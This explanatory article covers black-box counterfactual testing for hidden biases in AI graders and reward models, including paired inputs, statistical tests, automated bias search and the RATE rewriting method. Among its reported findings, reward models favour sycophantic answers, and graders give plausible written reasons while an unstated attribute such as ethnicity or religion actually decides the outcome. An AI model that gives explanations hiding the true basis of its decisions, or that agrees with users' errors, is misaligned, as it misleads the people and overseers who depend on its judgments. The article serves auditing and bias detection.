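# Black-box counterfactual testing for hidden biases in AI graders and evaluators

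## What AI graders do and what a hidden bias in one is

An AI grader is any AI model that scores, ranks or judges its input. AI graders mark student work, screen job applications and evaluate the output of other AI models. Counterfactual testing checks whether one feature of the input, such as an applicant's name or a single word in an essay, changes the grader's verdict. The tester makes two versions of the same input that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature, submits both and compares the results. The tester doesn't need to see inside the model, so people without special access to a grader can run the test.

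### Scores, choices and rankings

Graders differ in how many items they judge at once and what they return. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models used as judges, represents the process as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J receives n candidates and returns a result R. With one candidate, the result is usually a score, say from 1 to 10. With two, it is usually a choice of the better one, and with more, it is a ranking or a shortlist. The formats can partly be converted into one another. For example, *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes how to build a ranking by comparing every pair of candidates and counting the wins. Single scores matter most where a mark has to be meaningful without comparison to other candidates, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives rubric-based grading and student feedback as examples.

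A reward model is a grader whose numerical scores developers use to train or select other models. Developers train the reward model itself on people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that people choose answer y over answer y′ at 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))), where r is the reward model's score. People should therefore choose an answer that scores one point higher than the other about 73% of the time.

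Hiring is the best-documented use of AI graders outside AI development. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a Resume Genius survey in which 87% of hiring managers used AI in at least one part of recruitment, most commonly to screen applications. That figure only roughly indicates how common AI grading is, because it also includes tasks such as scheduling interviews and writing job adverts. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* gives figures by task from another survey, with 35% for screening or ranking applications and 21% for creating or scoring skills tests.

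When a grader helps to train another model, a preference too small to matter in any single score can have a large effect on that model. The simplest case is best-of-N selection, which generates N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that one raw answer in ten contains a certain phrase, that the answers are otherwise equally good, and that the reward model gives the phrase a bonus of a thousandth of a point. With sixteen candidates, at least one contains the phrase 81% of the time, so the phrase appears in 81% of the selected answers, up from 10% of the raw ones. A bonus ten times smaller would have the same effect. Real candidates differ in quality, so a tiny bonus decides the winner less often than this, but it still favors the phrase whenever candidates are nearly tied.

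Reinforcement learning against a reward model works similarly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If two answers are otherwise equal, adding a bonus of δ to one answer's reward multiplies its odds against the other by e^(βδ), which is about 7 when δ = 0.1 and β = 20.

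Shapira and colleagues also tested this on questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers earned the higher average reward. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so the grader's bias on a question predicted which way selection would shift the answers.

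OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a hidden bias in the reward signal used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Unknown to OpenAI's staff, the signal favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

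A grader can pick up preferences that nobody specified, like the one for goblins, from the text on which its developers first trained it and from the human choices used in later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on two different language models, Llama and Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based reward model scored variations of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one variations of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same human choices. If the people making those choices tend to pick answers that agree with the user, a reward model that fits their choices well will reward agreement. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recalls an older example from hiring, the 2018 report that an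 internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's".

### Black-box access

The direct way to look for such preferences would be to examine the training data or the model's internal activity, but outside testers can seldom do either. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) found that recent audits of leading systems relied mainly on black-box access, which lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and "outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal evaluations. Companies withhold the weights and data mostly for commercial reasons, because they sell the use of their best models through an interface, but sharing more would also carry security risks. Testers can go further with graders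 whose weights are public, such as the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied.

With only black-box access, a tester can still write any input, change it at will, submit it as often as the budget permits, and read the score and any explanation the grader gives. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum access an informative audit needs, and points out that the same procedure works on any kind of model because it makes no assumptions about the inner workings. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that the minimum is not enough, since an auditor who knows how developers trained a system can design more targeted tests. They can both be right, because a black-box tester can measure how a feature affects the score but has to guess which features to test.

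### The counterfactual pair

Call the feature under test the target attribute. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one item, one with the attribute and one without, and the paired difference is the first score minus the second. The quantity a test tries to estimate is the average of these differences over n items:

average effect = (1/n) × Σ [score(item with the attribute) − score(same item without it)]

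Comparing items that already have the attribute with items that lack it, instead of using pairs, can be misleading because the two groups may also differ in quality. In an invented example, a grader gives each of four reports a mark out of ten, and the attribute is the word "robust". Reports A and B contain the word and also happen to be the better reports.

| Report | As submitted | Score with "robust" | Score without it | Paired difference |
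|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | with | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| B | with | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| C | without | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| D | without | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The word "robust" lowers a report's score by one point every time, but the submitted reports that contain it average 7.5 and those that don't average 4.5. Someone who sees only these reports would conclude that the word adds three points, when the gap is there because better writers used the word more often. The error would be just as large with four thousand reports, because it comes from who uses the word.

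*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for measuring what reward models respond to, makes the same point with sentiment. If the negative texts in a collection also have more typos, the score gap between positive and negative texts reflects typos as well as sentiment, and can be large even for a reward model that ignores sentiment.

The goblin audit had a milder form of this problem. OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither, and found that the Nerdy reward scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This controls for differences between tasks, but the two outputs still differ in more than the creature word. The developers had designed the signal to reward playful language, and an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. A true pair would be identical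 except that one version replaces "goblin" with a less playful noun.

The average also depends on which items are included. Reber and colleagues separate the effect among items that already had the attribute from the effect among items that lacked it, and see no reason to expect the two to match. For example, a friendly closing line might raise the score of a curt letter but not a warm one. If warm letters usually have such a line and curt ones don't, deleting it from the warm letters will barely change their scores, while adding it to the curt letters will clearly raise theirs.

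When the grader returns a yes or no instead of a number, yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so the average effect is the difference in acceptance rates. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes. It can be high even when the average effect is near zero, because flips in opposite directions cancel in the average.

### Correspondence studies

Social scientists developed this kind of test for human decision-makers long before AI graders existed. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers written applications from invented candidates and vary a detail that signals a trait such as race. British researchers published one in 1970. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is the best-known American study. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés. For most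 advertisements they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and within each pair they randomly assigned one a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively White name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. The researchers estimated that a White name increased callbacks by as much as eight more years of experience did.

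Employers never received the same résumé under two names, which would have revealed the experiment, so these were not strictly pairs. Random assignment put the two sets of names on applications of equal quality over thousands of résumés, so a difference in average callback rates could only come from the names. This method estimates the average well but any single employer's behaviour poorly. Employers favoured white candidates for 8.4% of the advertisements and African-American candidates for 3.5%, and for most of the rest they called nobody. Measuring differences between companies took a much bigger experiment. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 firms and found an average gap of 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation between firms of 1.9 points.

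An AI grader removes this constraint, because a tester can submit the same application under two names in separate sessions, and the grader has no memory of the first when it reads the second. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They first compared a language model's raw approval rates for each group. These rates favoured Black and Hispanic applicants when only the top score counted as approval, and White applicants when the threshold was one point lower. The estimates were imprecise, and they could not separate bias in the model from differences in applicants' qualifications.

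The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. To check that the models picked up these cues, they also asked them to state each synthetic applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended ones at rates mostly above 90%. Across eight models, the versions with women's names scored moderately higher than those with men's, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored higher than the White ones. The models date from early 2024 or before, so the direction of the effect is weak evidence about current graders, but the design is still in use. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) uses a fully crossed version for hiring, lending and medical triage, giving the same base profiles names that signal different races and genders.

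### Descriptive and unjustified bias

Calling a grader biased can mean that an attribute causes a systematic shift in its decisions, or that this shift is unfair, and the two claims need different evidence. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use "bias" in the first sense in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A pair test can show such a shift, but not whether it is unfair. Their automated search found effects of gender and race, and also of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing. A preference for good English may be proper in admissions to a course taught in English and improper in hiring for a warehouse, but a pair test would measure it the same way in both cases.

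Calling an effect unjustified requires a separate standard, such as the grader's instructions, the law or the purpose of the decision. Researchers who run correspondence studies of hiring can leave that standard mostly unstated, because few people would defend scoring applicants by name. For other attributes, they need to argue that the effect is unjustified. For example, a grader that gives more weight to a report because it comes from a well-regarded laboratory may be making a mistake, or it may be using information that a careful human reader would also use.

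A bias counts as hidden when the instructions do not call for the effect and the grader's explanations do not state it. Checking the second condition requires reading the explanations as well as the scores. Arcuschin and colleagues counted an effect as unstated if the model cited the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 decided on loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one such pair, with identical debts and income, the model rejected one version, citing too high a ratio of debt to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that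 ratio.

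## Choosing which preferences to test

A pair test measures the effect of one attribute, so a tester who can't see inside the grader first needs a list of attributes to test. The list can come from a specific suspicion, from cases where the grader disagrees with people, or from another AI model that proposes candidates.

### A specific suspicion

Suspected biases take little effort to list, and the suspicions are often right. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) checked five high-quality reward models for previously reported faults and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted. It also found some less familiar problems, including a bias toward the style of particular models. Keeping the list short also makes the test more sensitive, because every extra candidate raises the standard of evidence for all of them, as explained below.

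A list of preferences written by hand leaves out biases that nobody suspects. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a standard ranking of reward models, often scores an answer higher when it has three spaces between words instead of one. Someone writing a list by hand would be unlikely to think of that preference.

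A test can also miss a real bias if it uses the wrong inputs. Wang and colleagues rewrote answers with and without seven familiar features, such as bold type and emojis. Using a list made no measurable difference on a broad mix of prompts (0.02 ± 0.14 points), but added 2.3 points when the user had asked for a how-to guide.

### Disagreements between the grader and people

If people have already graded the same items, a tester can collect the cases where the grader disagrees with them and look for what those cases share. This requires a lot of human labelling, and a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that it can reflect a bias in the model, a harmless difference or a bias in the people. The method also misses preferences that the grader and the people share, which is a serious limitation for reward models because they learn from people's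 choices.

One way to avoid the question of who is wrong is to use items with objectively correct answers. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts from seven known biases and has a "teacher" model rewrite wrong answers to display them. The teacher then infers further biases from the pairs that the grader misjudges and the grader's explanations. To test each candidate bias, the teacher writes it into the wrong answers of a separate test set, and the bias counts as confirmed if the grader's error rate rises at all. Across seven small open models, this procedure confirmed between 14 and 48 biases per model. Those counts probably include many false alarms, since a rewrite with no real effect would still raise the error rate by chance about half the time.

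To avoid the cost of human labels, Wang and colleagues use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of people. They call an attribute a bias if the reward model prefers it and Claude disprefers it. Ten candidate attributes met both conditions on fresh data. One was suggesting professional support to a conspiracy believer in distress, which many people would call good advice. Claude's preferences can differ from people's, so someone still has to review the list.

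### Candidates proposed by another model

When a model writes the list of preferences to test, the ones it can find depend on the examples it reads. Wang and colleagues showed their proposing model several answers to a prompt together with their scores, tested its suggestions, and asked for variations on the most promising ones. They found the reward model's preference for triple spaces partly by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the proposing model suggested testing typos, which lowered the reward model's scores. In the next rounds it suggested doubled words, which lowered scores more, and then extra spacing, which raised them.

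The researchers also planted preferences in a reward model to see whether the proposing model would suggest them. The proposing model did best when a good share of the sampled answers had the relevant feature and a good share lacked it, so a rare feature is unlikely to make the first list. The search found candidates in only 7 of 20 topics, and the researchers think it missed some biases but no obvious, pervasive ones.

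Arcuschin and colleagues instead show the proposing model only the inputs, not the grader's decisions. They tested seven models from 2025 as graders: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each model wrote out its reasoning before making a yes-or-no decision on each of 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

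The procedure runs as follows.

1. **Grouping.** Software sorts the inputs for a task into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. **Proposing.** A language model (OpenAI's o3) reads these 30 inputs and lists attributes that might sway a biased human evaluator. For each it writes one instruction for adding the attribute and one for removing it. This produced between 131 and 260 candidates per task, including some duplicates.
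3. **Making pairs.** A cheaper model follows the instructions to write a positive and a negative version of each input. Another model rates up to 100 pairs per attribute for unrelated changes, and the attribute survives if at least 75% of its pairs are acceptable.
4. **Removing stated reasons.** The grader first decides on the original inputs. If it cites an attribute as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the attribute drops out, because the aim is to find effects missing from the written reasoning. Later the same limit applies to the responses in pairs where the decision flipped. Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it.
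5. **Testing in stages.** The first stage uses 200 pairs per attribute and each later stage doubles the sample, until the evidence is strong enough, looks hopeless, or the inputs run out.

The model that proposes attributes reads at most about 2% of the inputs, so each attribute is tested almost entirely on data that was not used to propose it. This matters because an attribute chosen for looking influential in one set of decisions will tend to look influential again when tested on the same set.

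### Discordant pairs and McNemar's test

Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test for yes-or-no decisions. As an invented example, suppose a grader decides on 400 loan applications, each once with a certain sentence and once without it.

| | Approved without the sentence | Rejected without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with the sentence | 210 | 28 |
| Rejected with the sentence | 12 | 150 |

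The grader approves 238 applications with the sentence and 222 without it, a gap of four percentage points. In 360 pairs the decision is the same both times, and these pairs say nothing about which version the grader prefers. The evidence lies in the 40 discordant pairs, where the decision flips. If the sentence favoured neither side, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The flips went 28 to 12, and a fair coin tossed 40 times splits at least that unevenly about 1.7% of the time. McNemar's formula approximates this calculation. With b flips one way and c the other, it gives

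(b − c)² / (b + c) = (28 − 12)² / 40 = 6.4

which corresponds to a probability of about 1.1%.

That result would pass the usual 5% threshold if the tester were checking only one suspicion. But a tester who checks 100 attributes that have no effect should expect about five to pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of attributes, which gives 0.05/100 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. The sentence fails at this stricter threshold. With four times as many applications and the same proportions, the flips would split 112 to 48, the formula would give 25.6, and the sentence would pass with a probability below one in a million.

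Testing more preferences requires a stricter significance threshold for each one, so it takes more data to detect the same effect. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that with 1,600 pairs, a fifth of them discordant, an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.1 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.001, which is typical of their corrected tests, the gap must be 4.6 points for the same chance of detection.

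Checking the results after every stage creates the same problem, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. The researchers therefore use O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, which are very strict early on and relax as data accumulate. If the final threshold is 0.0005, stopping halfway requires a p-value below about one in a million. They also drop an attribute when its estimated chance of reaching significance falls below 1%, provided at least 25 pairs have flipped.

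Early stopping cut the cost by about a third. The whole project still took 2.3 million graded versions and cost about $5,000, or $97 per reported bias. Testing one grader with 1,000 inputs and 100 attributes would cost between $90 and $550 by the researchers' estimates, depending mostly on the grader's price.

### What the search found

The search reported 52 biases, though many overlap. In hiring, for example, six of the tested attributes were versions of gender, some changing pronouns and others first names. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points and averaged 3.4, so the 3.7-point gap by religion in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, described earlier, was close to the average. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence.

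The written reasoning often gave a legitimate-sounding explanation for a decision that the attribute had changed. In one pair of loan applications, a janitor earned $156,564 a year. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him for possible fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, citing a suspicious income, but approved the loan and called the same income strong when it described him as African American. The model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of its responses across the pairs where ethnicity changed its decision.

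A tester working from a list of protected groups would have found most of this. The surprising results involved language. QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was 4 percentage points higher when résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, which the job didn't require. To check whether the preference was for language skills in general, the researchers tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish added between 3.5 and 5 points, while French and German stayed mostly near zero. Mandarin added 5.5 points on one model and less on the others. The researchers took this to suggest an ethnic or cultural component. I would treat that as a lead at most, because each figure rests on 200 pairs, none remained statistically significant after correction, and the follow-up didn't include QwQ-32B.

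Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. The published example shows how hard it is to change tone alone. The casual applicant wants a vacation to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wants a "much-needed" vacation with his family, which is also a better reason for the loan. Formality had no significant effect when the researchers tested it in hiring.

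### What the search gets wrong or misses

The 30% rule excludes attributes that a grader cites often, so a grader with no reported biases may still be influenced by them. Good English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, several times the largest reported bias, but the search excluded it because the grader cited it in 79% of responses. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in university admissions largely because it discusses applicants' backgrounds openly. It discussed one attribute concerning race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A tester who wants to know everything that affects a grader's decisions should keep the attributes it cites and report them separately.

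The rule also depends on another model to decide whether a response cites an attribute. On 100 responses labelled by two of the researchers, this model was right 84% of the time. Most of its errors were marking citations that weren't there, which causes the rule to discard real hidden biases. It can also miss a citation by proxy, where the grader names a trait associated with a group instead of the group itself.

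To check the whole procedure, the researchers planted preferences in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to approve or reject according to a given attribute. In half the cases, they also told it to hide the preference. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences, always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. All six misses came from the citation check. The instruction was to "always" approve or reject, which made the planted preferences much easier to detect than a 3-point one. The test also didn't include attributes with no planted effect, so it can't directly estimate false alarms.

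Repeating the loan search on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds gives some idea of how stable the list of biases is. A gender bias appeared in all five runs, formality and English proficiency biases in four, and a minority ethnicity bias in only two. Biases that appeared in more than one run always had the same direction.

An attribute's absence from the list is weak evidence that it has no effect. In another check on Gemma 3 12B, the researchers measured nine hiring attributes on all the résumés, without early stopping. The four attributes that were significant in the main runs had an average effect of 1.6 points, while the other five averaged 2.0. This also casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that its reported effects are lower bounds. Strict thresholds miss real effects, but they also tend to select estimates that chance has inflated.

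In the appendix, only 35 of the 52 reported biases have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, although all 52 passed a much stricter test. This is probably because the researchers used Agresti–Caffo intervals, which are designed for two separate samples. These intervals ignore the pairing, so they are too wide.

Confounded pairs are a more serious problem. The quality check removed 42% of the attributes, and 65% of those in hiring. It dropped all three versions of résumé length because the model that shortened the résumés also cut achievements and job details. The search therefore could not test length, which is among the best-known biases of AI graders. The check also dropped school prestige, because some pairs compared a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college. Some confounded pairs presumably survived. When one researcher rated 75 pairs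 by hand, the checking model's rating was within one point of the researcher's on a five-point scale for only 80% of them.

The search tests only the preferences that the proposing model suggests, and that model may share blind spots with the grader. The researchers recommend adding candidates from people who know the field.

### Checking a reason in both directions

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the grader's decisions. They train a small language model to read two answers to the same question, one of which a reward model scored higher, and to propose reasons for the difference. Each reason has to describe a feature that an editor could add or remove. Another model then adds the feature to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one. If the reason is right, the first answer's score should rise and the second's should fall. The researchers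 then train the small model further to favour reasons that pass both checks over those that don't.

One example shows why the second direction helps. The question was "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed reason was that the better answer responded directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. But that answer had muddled the facts, even suggesting that cattle have wings, so the addition made it more accurate as well as more direct. The other edit separated directness from accuracy better because it kept the good answer's facts and moved the statement that cattle can't fly from the beginning to the end of the explanation. The score fell from 7.1 to 5.8.

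After training, between 38% and 48% of the proposed reasons passed both checks, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Without this training, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's reasons passed. The checks are lenient because they count any change in the right direction, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of worthless reasons would pass both. A tester could use the method to shortlist reasons, but would still need to test each one on many items, as Arcuschin and colleagues do, to learn how large and general the effect is.

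To find biases in particular, He and colleagues kept only reasons from pairs where the reward model's preference differed from people's. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, they identified six suspected biases, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's details back to them, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. This filter helps separate biases from good judgement, but it again misses any bias that people share with the reward model.

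## Making two versions that differ in one respect

If the attribute being tested is a particular word, name or sentence, a tester can make the counterfactual pair by editing it directly and leaving the rest of the text untouched. Attributes such as tone or complexity run through a whole text, so testers usually ask a language model to rewrite it, and the model tends to change other things as well.

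### Replacing a word or a name

Changing even one word can change more than the tester wants. Deleting "robust" from "a robust finding" also weakens the claim, so if the score drops, the grader could be responding to the weaker claim. Replacing "robust" with "solid" comes closer to testing the word itself.

Software can catch replacements that change more than intended. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), a study of chatbots whose users correct themselves, accepts an edit only if swapping one value in the original produces the new version and the new value is similar in length. This rule rejects changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends", which adds information. It can't detect a word of similar length that carries extra associations, which is the main difficulty with names.

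*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on hiring, lending and medical triage decisions by changing only the name on each profile. Ten volunteers who were asked what the 30 names signalled identified the intended race every time. But they also judged people with Black-coded names to be lower in socioeconomic status in 56% of ratings, and people with White-coded names in none. They took people with Hispanic-coded names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings. If a grader scores Greg Walsh and Jamal Washington differently, it could be responding to race, class or how common the name is.

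The usual check is to ask the grader what each name signals, as Gaebler and colleagues did with their teaching applications and *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) did in an audit of résumé screening. One model's answers don't transfer to another. When Morla and colleagues asked four models about the status each name signals, the share of Black-coded names read as lower-status ranged from 93% to zero. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which varies the founder's name and pronouns in a startup pitch, took its 36 names from ChatGPT and did not validate them. If a tested model doesn't associate a name with its intended origin, the audit could miss a real effect of origin.

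Testers can also remove names that might distort the result and check whether it still holds. Morla and colleagues found that White male names scored lowest in four hiring comparisons, and that volunteers found some of these names relatively hard to pronounce. Removing everyone called Schroeder, a group that included the hardest name to pronounce, left the direction of the result unchanged in three of the four comparisons.

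Language models split text into units called tokens, and names also differ in how many tokens they take. "Emily" can be one token while "Emilee" is two, as *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) points out. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 7,469 fairly common first names and the tokenizers of 12 model families. They found that 47.2% of the White-associated names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with only 17.6% of the Black-associated names. Even when they matched single-token and split names on frequency, length and strength of demographic association, the two kinds produced different internal probabilities for words such as "excellent" and "promising". This is evidence more about the models' internal activity than about their final scores, but matching names on length and frequency is an easy precaution.

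Another check is to replace the name with something meaningless. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, did this with a search model that scores how well a document fits a query. Swapping one name for another changed the score by 11.4% on average, compared with 13.7% for replacing the name with an invented string and 1.5% for changing a number. Each figure rests on only five swaps, but a large response to a name isn't enough to show a response to race or gender. Neutral edits, which keep the meaning, give a more general measure of how much the score moves for unrelated reasons.

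### Adding a label or a sentence

A source label tells the grader who or what produced an item. Comparing a labelled version only with an unlabelled one mixes the effect of the particular source with the effect of having any label, since any label lengthens the input and suggests that the item's origin matters. Adding a third version with a different source label separates the two effects. For example, if a grader gives an essay 6 without a label, 7 with "Source: Oxford University" and 7 with "Source: Greenfield College", having a label raises the score by one point and the choice between these two sources makes no difference.

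Removing a label from a real document is harder, because the text may identify its source in other ways, such as a letterhead or a mention of "our laboratory". Morla and colleagues avoided this problem by writing profiles without names, pronouns, ages, locations or any employer that might hint at identity. They screened the profiles with software and reviewed every flag by hand. The manual review was useful because the software could mistake harmless text for a personal detail, as with one profile's mention of a 40-year-old parking structure.

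Inserting a sentence raises the same problem as adding a label, because even a sentence with no relevant content can change a model's response. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025), Salimian, Uddin and colleagues asked chatbots questions that invite stereotypes, with and without an added opening. When asked which of two groups could never afford food, GPT-4.1-mini answered "Neither". When the question began "This is purely a hypothetical scenario to reflect upon", the model named one of the groups.

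Salimian and colleagues used another model to reject openings that changed a question's meaning, but the filter was lenient. Before a question about whether men or women are lazier, it allowed the opening "Both men and women are portrayed as degraded", which isn't neutral. GPT-4o-mini had refused to choose, but chose men after this opening. These are single exchanges, so some of the changes in answers may be random.

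A tester who adds a sentence about an award, for example, should therefore make a control version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place. Morla and colleagues used a similar control when they tested whether asking a model to reason first changes its decisions. They added a 101-character request to reason in one condition, and 107 characters of procedural instruction that didn't ask for reasoning in the control. If the control shifts the decisions as much as the request does, the shift can't be attributed to reasoning.

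### Having a model rewrite the text

For broader attributes, the tester gives a model an instruction such as "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change nothing else". Models generally make the requested change, but they also fix typos, tidy the formatting and alter the length.

Some side effects are easy to measure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and a score for similarity in meaning. These checks should cover every pair, because an average can hide failures. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) reports 80 rewrites that were supposed to stay within 15% of the original length. The median rewrite was 99.1% as long as its original, but 16 of the 80 missed the target. A small edit distance can also mislead, since deleting the word "not" changes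 little text but can reverse the meaning.

Telling the rewriter where to edit helps. *RewardExplainer* first had a model quote the passages that showed a feature, then had a second model edit the answer using those passages as a guide. Edits that removed a feature averaged 9.3 out of 10 for being clean and minimal, compared with 8.0 when the rewriter got only a general instruction. Edits that added a feature improved less, from 9.4 to 9.6. The procedure also discarded features that didn't clearly distinguish the two answers, so part of the gain may come from easier edits. Even guided edits can change two things at once, like the one that made the answer about flying cattle both more direct and more accurate.

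### RATE: rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), to cope with imperfect rewrites. It compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both versions contain the rewriter's side effects.

Suppose a reward model gives every text 4 points, plus 1 if it has the target attribute and 2 if it has no typos. The original text has the attribute and some typos. The rewriter removes the attribute as instructed but also corrects the typos, and a second rewrite restores the attribute.

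| Version | Attribute | Spelling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | present | typos | 5 |
| Rewrite | absent | clean | 6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | present | clean | 7 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 5 − 6 = −1, which suggests the reward model penalizes the attribute. Comparing the two rewrites gives 7 − 6 = +1, the true effect. A larger sample wouldn't correct the first estimate if the rewriter fixes typos every time.

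The paper's samples include a real example of this. The attribute was whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should hardly affect the reward. One review began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date". The rewriter changed this to "Picture being asked by your date", fixing the typos as well, then restored the vowel with "Imagine being asked by your date". The three versions received rewards of 0.064, 0.096 and 0.095, in that order. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −0.032 for the vowel, which is large given that most of the sample texts scored between 0.05 and 0.17. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives −0.001.

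To state the estimator exactly, let R be the reward, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of text y with and without the attribute. For each text, RATE calculates a difference d:

- if the original has the attribute, d = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if the original lacks it, d = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

In both lines, d is the reward with the attribute minus the reward without it. The average of d over the originals that had the attribute estimates the attribute's effect on such texts, and the average over the remaining originals estimates its effect on texts that lacked it. The average over all the originals estimates the overall effect. If a grader chooses between two answers, the tester can submit the two rewrites together.

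Reber and colleagues prove that these averages are correct in expectation under two main assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects are equally likely whether it adds or removes the attribute. The other is that the reward is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the side effects and one that depends on the attribute and everything the rewriter leaves unchanged. The side effects then add the same expected amount to the reward of both rewrites, so they cancel in the subtraction.

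Changing the invented example shows how each assumption can fail. Suppose the rewriter also inserts a useful illustration, worth 1 point, whenever it adds the attribute. The second rewrite would then earn 8, and RATE's estimate would be +2 instead of +1. Or suppose the attribute earns its point only in cleanly spelled text. It would then have no effect on the original, but RATE's estimate would still be +1 because both rewrites are cleanly spelled. That estimate would be wrong for the texts people actually submit.

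RATE also fails when the second rewrite can't restore what the first one removed. In one of the paper's samples, the original summarised a conversation about treating anxiety and scored 0.164. The rewriter made it unhelpful by cutting it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When told to make that helpful again, the rewriter offered to assist and asked for more details, which scored 0.040. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it gives helpfulness an effect of −0.007. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives +0.117, which is surely closer to the truth. The rewriter hadn't seen the user's original request, which the researchers acknowledge could be a problem for attributes like helpfulness.

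Reading a sample of rewrites catches most such failures. Reber and colleagues noticed that the rewriter sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, so they told it not to. They also found texts for which the attribute made no sense. For example, the rewriter changed a neutral question about folding clothes so that they are "always the same size" into one about making them "annoyingly the same size".

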